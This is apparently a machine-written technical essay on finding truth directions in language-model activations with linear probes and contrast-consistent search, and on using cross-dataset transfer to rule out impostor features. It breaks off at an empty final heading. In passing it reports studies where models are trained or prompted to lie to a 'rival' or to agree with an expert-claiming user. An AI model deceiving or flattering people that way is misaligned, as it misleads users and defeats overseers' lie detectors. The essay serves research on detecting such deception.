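# Cross-dataset transfer as a test of truth directions in language models

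## Truth directions, probes and the question of what a probe has found

A truth direction is a line through the space of a language model's internal numbers, with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, look for such directions because language models sometimes write false text even when their internal state seems to contain the right answer. They mainly use probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input and output a label such as "true" or "false". The main difficulty is that a probe can separate true statements from false ones very well without measuring truth, if some other property correlates with truth in the statements used.

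### Activations and directions

A language model takes in a text as a row of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called the activation, and updates that list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the list it receives, so the activation at a late layer is the token's starting representation plus the outputs of all the layers so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) centre their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In that model, a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, one per token at each layer, from which a researcher has to pick one.

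Researchers usually read activations at the last token of the statement, often its full stop. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so of the statement's tokens, only the last can draw on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, supported this choice with an experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false claim "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had it continue the words "This statement is:". Then they swapped in single activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The answer moved with swaps at the city's name, at the claim's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth in the second of these groups.

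An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a feature as a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, along which the activations for inputs about cats lie far out. The hypothesis holds for some features and fails for others. Barez and colleagues list several kinds of counterexample and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. Researchers therefore need evidence from data before concluding that truth has a direction.

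### Fitting a probe

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" and "The city of Baghdad is in China", with one true and one false statement for each large city on their list. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so that the country alone would not show whether a statement was true. To fit a probe, a researcher runs every statement through the model, stores the activation over the full stop, and labels it 1 for true or 0 for false. A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold. It multiplies each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction, adds up the products, and classifies the statement as true if the sum exceeds the threshold.

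The simplest way to get the direction is to average the true points, average the false points, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. This is the difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. The other common method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

P(true | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

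Here x is the activation, and fitting finds the direction w that makes the given labels most probable. With both methods, researchers usually subtract the overall mean from the activations first, which puts the threshold at zero.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose activations had only two numbers, that truth added (1, 0) to an activation and falsehood subtracted it, and that a second feature, such as whether the city is a capital, added or subtracted (1, 1) regardless of truth. The true statements then lie at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along truth but gives the true statement at (0, −1) and the false one at (0, 1) the same score of zero. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from truth. The capital feature doesn't affect the score along this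 direction, so all four statements are classified correctly.

Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression in general terms. To classify new statements of the same kind as the fitting data, they correct the difference-of-means score with the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which tilts the decision boundary without changing θ. For other kinds of statements, they use θ without the correction. A probe can therefore score well on the fitting data without its direction pointing along truth, even in a case this small, where truth does have a direction.

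### Scoring a probe

The standard score is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The toy case has four true-false pairs. The difference of means orders three correctly and ties on the fourth, for an AUROC of 0.875, while logistic regression orders all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1. A badly placed threshold can ruin a probe's accuracy but doesn't affect its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

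An AUROC of 0.5 means that the probe's ranking of the statements has no overall relation to their truth, though another direction might rank them usefully. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe scored every false statement above every true one. This is as informative as a perfect score, because flipping the probe's sign changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a.

Poulis and colleagues found this second failure with city statements. Their probes separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly from layer 4 on. When the statements contained "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. In the running example, the false "The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq" would score above the true "The city of Baghdad is not in China". A feature such as "these two names belong together" would produce that order, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might encode this sort of close association.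 An AUROC near 0 therefore gives a clue to what the probe measures, while one near 0.5 gives almost none.

A model can still encode the truth when a probe's score is inverted, though such a score is easily misread as a sign that the truth has been lost. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which it should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, correctly to an "ally" and report the opposite to a "rival". At the model's final layer, probes fitted to the true bit on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Reversing the probes' scores gives 0.994, so the activations still separated the two values of the bit almost completely. The problem was that the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same on ally trials, so the fitting data could not determine which of them the probes learned.

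### Truth, belief and correlates

City statements raise the same problem, with more possible explanations for a probe's score. A low score for "The city of Baghdad is in China" may reflect a fact about Iraq, the model, or the sentence.

In most of this literature, "truth" means the factual truth of a declarative statement. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude correct answers to questions, dishonest expressions of opinion, and compliance, such as when a user orders the model to answer wrongly and it obeys.

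A model's beliefs, loosely meaning what it treats as true, can differ from the truth because models make mistakes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes the general point that a model can represent truth and still assign the wrong value to a particular claim. A probe that reads belief should therefore be wrong where the model is wrong. The paper also requires that the model use the representation. If researchers alter it and the model's performance does not suffer, there is little reason to call it a belief.

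*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief more practically, as whatever its ordinary assistant persona says consistently (here, over five sampled answers) when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, which was reasonable for testing whether a probe can recover the default belief while the model plays a character who contradicts it. But belief and truth coincide on all of these questions, so the data cannot show which of the two a probe tracks. Distinguishing them requires statements that the model gets wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined such cases by applying probes from ordinary true/false datasets to the model's own answers. The probe scores could diverge from actual correctness, yet they predicted whether the model would retract an answer, which is consistent with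 the probes tracking belief.

The remaining possibility is that the probe has found a correlate of truth, a property that goes with truth in the dataset. For example, the true statement "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" is also more probable as text than a false version naming another country, more people would accept it, and its pairing of city and country appears more often in print. Across their city statements, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) mentions another possible correlate, what a person named in the text would believe, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) names style, topic and the frequency of a claim in the training text.

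A probe can score well by detecting something that is merely correlated with the concept it is meant to find. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested this by probing a text classifier for a concept that the classifier did not use. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's task in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50 per cent, as it should be for an absent concept. Accuracy rose as the correlation was strengthened, although the concept was still absent. Truth may well be present in a large language model, but the experiment shows that a probe could score about as high if it were not.

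### What would show that a probe reads truth

If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on city statements it has not seen, the model's activations contain something that separates the true statements from the false ones. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) complains that researchers have drawn much larger conclusions from such results, often in terms they never defined, and adds that a good score does not show whether the model uses the information.

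One standard safeguard is the control task. The researcher refits the probe on the same examples with random labels and subtracts the new accuracy from the original; the difference is the probe's selectivity. This catches probes flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels. Barez and colleagues also take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, which seems too generous for truth. Random labels are unrelated to both truth and text probability, so a probe that detects only text probability would be just as selective.

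Testing a probe on new statements from the same template does not help either, because they carry the same correlate. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) raises this objection to several earlier studies, which tested probes on data from their training datasets or closely related ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes performance on unfamiliar data over performance on familiar data for a related reason: early truth probes failed on negated statements.

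The question matters in practice because people would most like to use such a probe on claims they cannot easily check themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) begins with ways that training can lead a model away from truth. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may produce errors they cannot detect. The second problem grows as people give models harder work. A probe on the activations might then provide a check that does not depend on what the model writes. In one of the paper's tests, a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of a question-answering model's own outputs from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of a probe on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

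Claims that nobody can check have no labels, so a researcher has to fit the probe on checkable claims, like the one about Baghdad, and then rely on it elsewhere. A probe that detects what educated people believe would do as well as a truth probe on every statement that educated people can label correctly. It would fail on the statements they get wrong, which is where an overseer needs help. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

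Researchers have proposed two ways to narrow down what a probe has found without labels for the hard cases. The first uses consistency. Truth obeys logical rules, such as that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so Burns and colleagues use contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, to look for a direction that obeys them too. The second uses transfer, which means fitting the probe on one dataset and testing it on others with different topics and sentence forms. Researchers expect that a property that merely accompanies truth in the first dataset will stop matching it in at least one of the others.

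## Features that satisfy consistency without being truth

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in December 2022, arguing that few features of a language model besides truth would have the logical consistency that CCS searches for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues then proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a perfectly consistent probe exists for any yes/no property of the questions. In their experiments, some CCS probes learned something other than the right answers.

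### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from yes/no questions without their answers. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For example, x⁺ is "Is Baghdad in Iraq? Yes" and x⁻ is "Is Baghdad in Iraq? No". The researcher runs both through the model and stores the activation at the last token of each. One text in every pair is true, but CCS has no label showing which.

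The two activations also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". This difference could mask any effect of truth, so CCS normalises the activations by subtracting the mean of all the x⁺ activations from each x⁺ activation, and doing the same for x⁻. The difference between true and false texts remains after the subtraction if the right answer is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, because each group then contains both true and false texts. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS probes only on correct solutions to maths problems, and the probes did significantly worse than with a balanced set. Training only on incorrect solutions did no harm, although by the same reasoning it should have.

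A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability p(x) that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so CCS adds a confidence term, the squared minimum, which is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is zero. If a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text about Baghdad and 0.2 to the "No" text, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if it gave 0.5 to both texts, and 1 if it gave 0 to both.

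CCS answers a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 here, and choosing "yes" if the result is above 0.5. However, the loss does not determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, though they also describe how logical conjunctions could in principle identify the correct reading without labels. With this scoring rule, every probe gets at least 50 per cent, and a probe with random weights can score well above that by luck. Farquhar and colleagues therefore included untrained random probes as a baseline.

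In the original results, CCS did well for a method without labels. It averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS should find truth in particular because truth has consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Their argument depends heavily on this premise, because nothing in the loss besides consistency relates to truth.

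### Any yes/no feature has a perfect probe

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues concerns the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Substituting these values into the loss gives:

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is zero

The loss is a sum of squares, so it cannot be less than zero. The probe's answer to the question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

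For an absurd example, let h be 1 if the question contains the letter b and 0 if it does not.

| Question | Right answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Baghdad in Iraq? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Baghdad in China? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Chicago in Canada? | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Chicago in Illinois? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe answers "yes" to both questions about Baghdad and "no" to both about Chicago. It gets two of the four right, and would still get two right if its answers were reversed. Its loss is zero, as it would be for a probe for truth or for any of the other 14 ways of assigning "yes" and "no" to four questions.

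The letter b is thus an impostor feature, a feature other than truth that passes the same test as truth on the data used. The probe uses both the letter and the answer, giving 1 to a text if the question contains a b and the answer is "Yes", or if the question has no b and the answer is "No". Truth works the same way, since a text is true if the right answer is yes and the text ends in "Yes", or if the right answer is no and it ends in "No". Comparing any property of a question with the answer word produces a feature that is perfectly consistent across the pair.

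Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that starts from any probe. Given an arbitrary set of answers, g, they construct a new probe by replacing p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻) wherever the original probe's answer disagrees with g. The new probe gives the answers in g and has the same loss as the original. In the Baghdad example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the averaged prediction falls from 0.85 to 0.15 and the answer changes to "no". The consistency term stays at 0.01.

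The theorem requires a small correction to the confidence term. The original term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so it would drop from 0.04 to 0.01 in this example. Farquhar and colleagues considered this bias unmotivated. They replaced the minimum with the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which makes the term 0.01 in both cases, and used the corrected loss in their experiments.

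The theorems prove that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. If there are fewer training texts than dimensions in each activation, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of those texts, so requiring linearity rules out little. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that probing datasets can easily be this small. But a probe that had fitted the letter b in this way would probably fail on new questions. The probe CCS finds in practice depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and the loss gives no reason to expect that probe to track truth.

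### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and also used T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. For each setting they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. They also ran two standard methods on the differences between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

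The simplest experiment used film reviews, with contrast pairs ending in "positive" and "negative". On ordinary prompts, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately. The experimenters then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in each pair for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. PCA and k-means separated the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

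When the task was instead to name the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found the right answer despite the added words, while CCS sometimes found the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to them.

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the film-review experiment on Mistral-7B with other random words. CCS averaged 53 per cent accuracy, but logistic regression trained with labels reached 94 per cent on the same kind of activations, so the model still represented the right answers.

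In an online discussion of the 2023 paper, a reader objected that a random-word probe should not have a low CCS loss. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives 1 to both, which makes the consistency term (1 − 0)² = 1. One of the paper's authors replied that the probe detects a combination of words. It gives 1 to texts with "positive" and "Banana" or with "negative" and "Shed", and 0 to the rest, so exactly one text in each pair gets 1, as in the first theorem.

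Normalisation doesn't remove the combination. Half of the texts with "positive" contain "Banana" and half contain "Shed", so the combination averages out within that group and subtracting the mean doesn't change it. Normalisation doesn't remove truth either, for the same reason.

The reply answers the objection only if the model represents the combination along its own direction, separate from any directions for the individual words, because a linear probe could not detect it otherwise. The reader found this hard to believe, since a model has no obvious use for such a feature. The author had seen it in plots that were not in the paper, and speculated that models compute such combinations because they are generally useful. Laurito and colleagues adopt the same explanation and cite later evidence that models do represent these combinations, known in logic as exclusive or (XOR). If so, many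 more features could satisfy consistency without being truth than a researcher would think to list, because each feature can combine with the answer word.

### A character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues next tested a more natural distraction than adding "Banana" to the end of half the texts. They used the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt introduced as an expert on film reviews. Each prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Most of the probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's sentiment. A single mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the instruction-trained model needed several repetitions to give a similar one.

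Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probes may have found something simpler than a representation of what Alice believes. The word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the answer, and a probe that checks whether the two words match would produce the same results. The experiment is good evidence that CCS can find a feature other than truth, but not that this feature represents Alice's belief.

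Another experiment ruled out this simple matching of words. The task was to choose a text's topic from two options, and half of the texts were about companies. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly about other topics but wrongly about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not contain her answer for the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla still gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer for companies.

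If this result is general, it is the most worrying one, because representing a character's beliefs could help a language model in many contexts. But T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate with the same prompts, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on any of the three models they tried. They also found that Alice's explicit opinion misled probes less than the 2023 paper suggests. The evidence that CCS picks up prominent words is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it picks up an unstated point of view.

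### Why prominent features win

If the loss cannot distinguish truth from other features, something else must determine which feature CCS finds. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Part of their evidence is that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They argued that since PCA ignores consistency, the consistency term probably contributes little to CCS.

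That argument is weaker than it looks, because the PCA in question runs on differences within contrast pairs. Laurito and colleagues show why this matters. Let X and Y be the positions of the two normalised activations along some direction. Both have a mean of zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is:

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on these differences therefore favors directions with roughly the same properties as CCS does, so the two methods could agree even if consistency mattered a great deal.

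Schouten and Bloem tested how much each term of the CCS loss contributes by training probes on Llama-2-7B with one term removed. On Marks and Tegmark's city statements, full CCS reached 99 per cent accuracy, while the confidence term alone reached 98 per cent on average and the consistency term alone reached 70. Results were similar on several other datasets.

Their explanation is that a probe can satisfy the consistency term by choosing a direction along which the activations hardly vary. All the probabilities are then close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 but carries no information. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, where large features lie. This helps if truth is one of the largest differences within the pairs, as in a carefully built dataset, but hurts if some other feature is larger.

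There may also be no single best direction. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Fabien Roger, who trained a series of CCS probes, each orthogonal to all the previous ones. On UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it may be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

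One CCS author replied that the 20 directions need not represent 20 different features. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, many different planes will separate them, and the resulting probes may give nearly the same answers. This seems broadly right. Roger's experiment shows that CCS does not identify a unique direction, but the accuracies alone do not show that the probes would disagree on questions without labels.

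### Attempted repairs and later results

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove prominent distractions before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each contrast pair, clusters these averages, and applies the CCS normalisation separately within each cluster. In the random-word experiment, successful clustering puts the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. Every text in the "Banana" cluster that ends in "positive" then has the misleading combination. Subtracting the mean of these texts removes the combination but leaves truth, because some of the texts are true and others false.

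The method raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 per cent with random words, and from 56 to 77 per cent with Alice's opinion. The improvement depends on the averages carrying no information about the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues say seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It may not hold for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the whole review, so their average could well reflect whether the review is positive. If the clusters followed that difference, the method would erase the feature it is meant to protect.

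Cluster normalisation also did not remove the effect of prompts. Farquhar and colleagues had found that probes became more accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt described a careful professor who took every question literally. Laurito and colleagues found the same effect on another dataset, where the professor prompt raised the accuracy of CCS from 66 to 76 per cent, and cluster normalisation changed neither figure by more than a point. They state that their method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

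Schouten and Bloem used the competing features to diagnose problems with the data. Their version of CCS finds directions along which the two activations in a pair cancel when added together, relative to how much the activations vary there. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution that doesn't depend on random starting values. The solution is a ranked list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. One eigenvalue far above the rest is a sign that the dataset isolates a single feature.

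On COPA, a dataset of questions about likely causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction had an accuracy of 53 per cent. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this direction mostly separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70 per cent accuracy. The method thus revealed a feature that competes with truth, but ranked it first, and labels were needed to identify the second direction as the better one. Burns had earlier proposed listing the few truth-like features and choosing among them, which would also require further information.

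CCS is still in use. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on it and says the probe's output can be interpreted as the model's internal estimate of a proposition's truth. Given the earlier results, that interpretation needs evidence beyond a low loss.

Newer unsupervised methods have also struggled when the desired concept is not prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the algorithm did no better than guessing. The task was meant to be impossible, since nothing told the model about this preference. The failure is still relevant to truth, because coherence among the labels gave the algorithm no way to find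 the intended concept.

Canavan and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison in early 2026. To test distracting features, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to school maths problems and added a feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods, including CCS and PCA, fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement is the most salient of these features to the model, but their only measure of salience is the drop in accuracy. They also tried cluster normalisation on some of their data, but it did not change their overall conclusions.

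Their test on political statements is harder to dismiss as artificial because the distracting feature was already in the text. The statements came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and each had uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The model had only been pretrained, so the test doesn't show whether instruction training would give some protection, as it seemed to in T5-FLAN-XXL.

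## The argument from transfer, premise by premise

Many features satisfy consistency, so the case that a probe detects truth usually rests on transfer instead. The argument is that a direction that also works on new kinds of statements is more likely to represent truth than one that works only on the kinds it was fitted to. How much more likely depends on which new statements the researcher picks.

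### The test

In a transfer test, the researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a fitting method, and fits a single direction to one or more labelled datasets. The researcher then applies that direction, without refitting it or changing its sign, to another dataset that differs from the fitting data in an identifiable way, such as its topic or its use of the word "not". The result is the direction's AUROC on the new statements. The researcher should use the new dataset's labels only to calculate this score.

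That rule is easy to break. The scoring rule for CCS, which tries both signs and keeps the better one, would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9 and hide a complete failure of transfer. The choice of layer can also depend on the test labels. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built datasets for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and fitted probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They picked the layer and fitting method that transferred best among these five kinds, so their scores for transfer among the five are probably slightly too high. Their scores on other datasets do not have this problem, because they did not use those datasets to make the choice.

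Centring is a milder case. Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's own mean activation before plotting it. This can change a probe's accuracy, though not its AUROC. Someone who needs centring to get good accuracy needs a batch of new statements with a reasonable mix of true and false, so they could not use the probe on a single claim.

### Why a random held-out split is not enough

Researchers normally test a classifier on a random part of the dataset that they set aside before fitting. This shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot show whether a probe detects truth or a confound, as a short calculation demonstrates.

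Suppose a probe reads only some yes/no property of the text, and the property matches the truth label for a share p of the true statements and the same share of the false ones. A random true statement outscores a random false one with probability p², and the two tie with probability 2p(1 − p). Counting ties as half gives:

AUROC = p² + p(1 − p) = p

If the property matches truth 95 per cent of the time, a probe that reads only the property has an AUROC of 0.95. A random split leaves the match rate the same in both parts, apart from sampling error, so the held-out score is also about 0.95. Collecting more statements of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise. The score falls to 0.5 on a dataset where the property matches truth half the time, and to 0.05 where it matches 5 per cent of the time.

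The gap can be just as large with real probes. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, fitting probes on four fifths of a dataset, testing them on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. The probes scored above 0.95 on every dataset. But when they applied the probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth to cases where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, the AUROC was only about 0.55.

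A different dataset is a better test than a held-out split only if p changes for the confound in question. Marks and Tegmark's correlations between truth and text probability show that a confound can persist even when the subject changes a lot.

| Dataset | Example of a true statement | Correlation of truth with text probability |
|---|---|---|
| City statements | The city of Baghdad is in Iraq | 0.85 |
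| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "nariz" means "nose" | 0.95 |
| Negated city statements | The city of Baghdad is not in China | −0.63 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" | −0.89 |

Transfer from city statements to their negations is a much better test for detecting a probe that tracks only text probability than transfer from cities to Spanish words, even though it looks like a smaller change. Such a probe should do at least as well on the Spanish words as on the cities, despite the entirely different subject matter. It should do worse than chance on the negations, which keep all the cities and countries and add one word, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model assigns the highest probability to "France", which makes the statement false.

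### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. If the model represents truth along a single direction, that direction separates true from false statements in all the datasets.
2. Most impostor features go with truth in some of the datasets only.
3. So when a probe transfers, the odds that it reads truth go up.

The conclusion is about a change in the odds. It is compatible with truth remaining unlikely after a successful test, which matters later.

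### Would a truth direction transfer?

The first premise is close to true by definition, but only for a model that has a general truth direction, and some models may not. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", while in LLaMA-2-70B they separated along a common direction. LLaMA-2-7B mostly grouped these statements by surface features, such as the presence of the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features, large models represent more abstract ones, and models in between may represent something like "accurate factual recall". If so, a failure of transfer in a small model may only mean that the model doesn't represent truth in general.

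The choice of layer adds a similar complication. Complex statements, such as two claims joined by "and", separate into true and false at later layers than simple statements do. A layer that suits simple fitting data may therefore be too early for complex test data.

A more serious problem is that the test uses the fitted direction, which may not be the model's truth direction even if the model has one. Marks and Tegmark consider a model with two features, one that correlates with truth in both datasets and another that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. Their example of the second feature is close association, as between Beijing and China.

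Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first represents truth and is a for a true statement and −a for a false one. The second represents association and is b if the city and country belong together and −b if they do not. Plain true statements then lie at (a, b) and plain false ones at (−a, −b), so the difference of means is (2a, 2b). Adding "not" reverses which pairings are true, so true negated statements lie at (a, −b) and false ones at (−a, b). The frozen direction gives the true negated statements a score of 2a² − 2b² and the false ones a score of 2b² − 2a².

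| Size of truth, a | Size of association, b | Score of true negated statements | Score of false negated statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | −6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −6 | 6 | 0 |

The model in this example has a perfect truth direction in all three rows. Only the relative size of the two features determines whether the probe passes, scores at chance or comes out inverted.

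Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression through the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. The example gives right angles when a = b, since plain statements then separate along (1, 1) and negated ones along (1, −1). The progression would therefore make sense if truth grows relative to association with depth, though other explanations are possible.

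Fitting on both datasets together removes the problem, at least in the example. The true statements have mean (a, 0) and the false ones have mean (−a, 0), so association cancels and the fitted direction is exactly the truth direction. But the negated statements can then no longer serve as a test of transfer, so testing the probe requires a third kind of statement.

### Would an impostor fail?

The second premise is plausible for features that correlate with truth only because of the particular dataset. There is no reason to expect a probe that detects the letter b in a question to track truth in a new dataset, and the table of correlations shows that the correlation between text probability and truth changes sign when "not" appears. Many such features should fail to track truth in at least some other datasets.

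A thought experiment from the online discussion of CCS shows that transfer can rule out directions that consistency cannot. In it, a model stores each fact in its own coordinate, with 1 for the true version of the statement and −1 for the false version. If there are d facts, any direction made up of 1s and −1s gives the two versions of each statement opposite scores. There are 2^d such directions, all perfectly consistent, but only one gives the true version the higher score for every fact.

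Now suppose there are three facts and a researcher fits a difference of means to the first two, which gives the direction (1, 1, 0). Both versions of the third statement score zero, so the AUROC on the new fact is 0.5. No probe would transfer to new facts in this model. If a probe does transfer in a real model, the activations must contain something that different facts share, which consistency alone cannot establish.

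The datasets a probe transfers across may have something other than truth in common. The reader who proposed the thought experiment expected real models to store facts in groups, such as the things that Democrats believe and Republicans do not, rather than one by one. A probe fitted to some facts in a group could transfer to the rest of the group and still fail outside it. Testing the probe on five more datasets from the same group would look like impressive transfer.

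The second premise therefore depends on the datasets as much as on the impostors. Even if most impostors fail on some dataset, researchers will only see the failure if they test on that dataset. One way to ensure this is to build a dataset around a specific confound. Marks and Tegmark did this for text probability with 10,000 texts that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. A probe fitted to these texts can learn text probability but not truth, so its score on true and false statements shows how well text probability alone can distinguish them.

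### The odds

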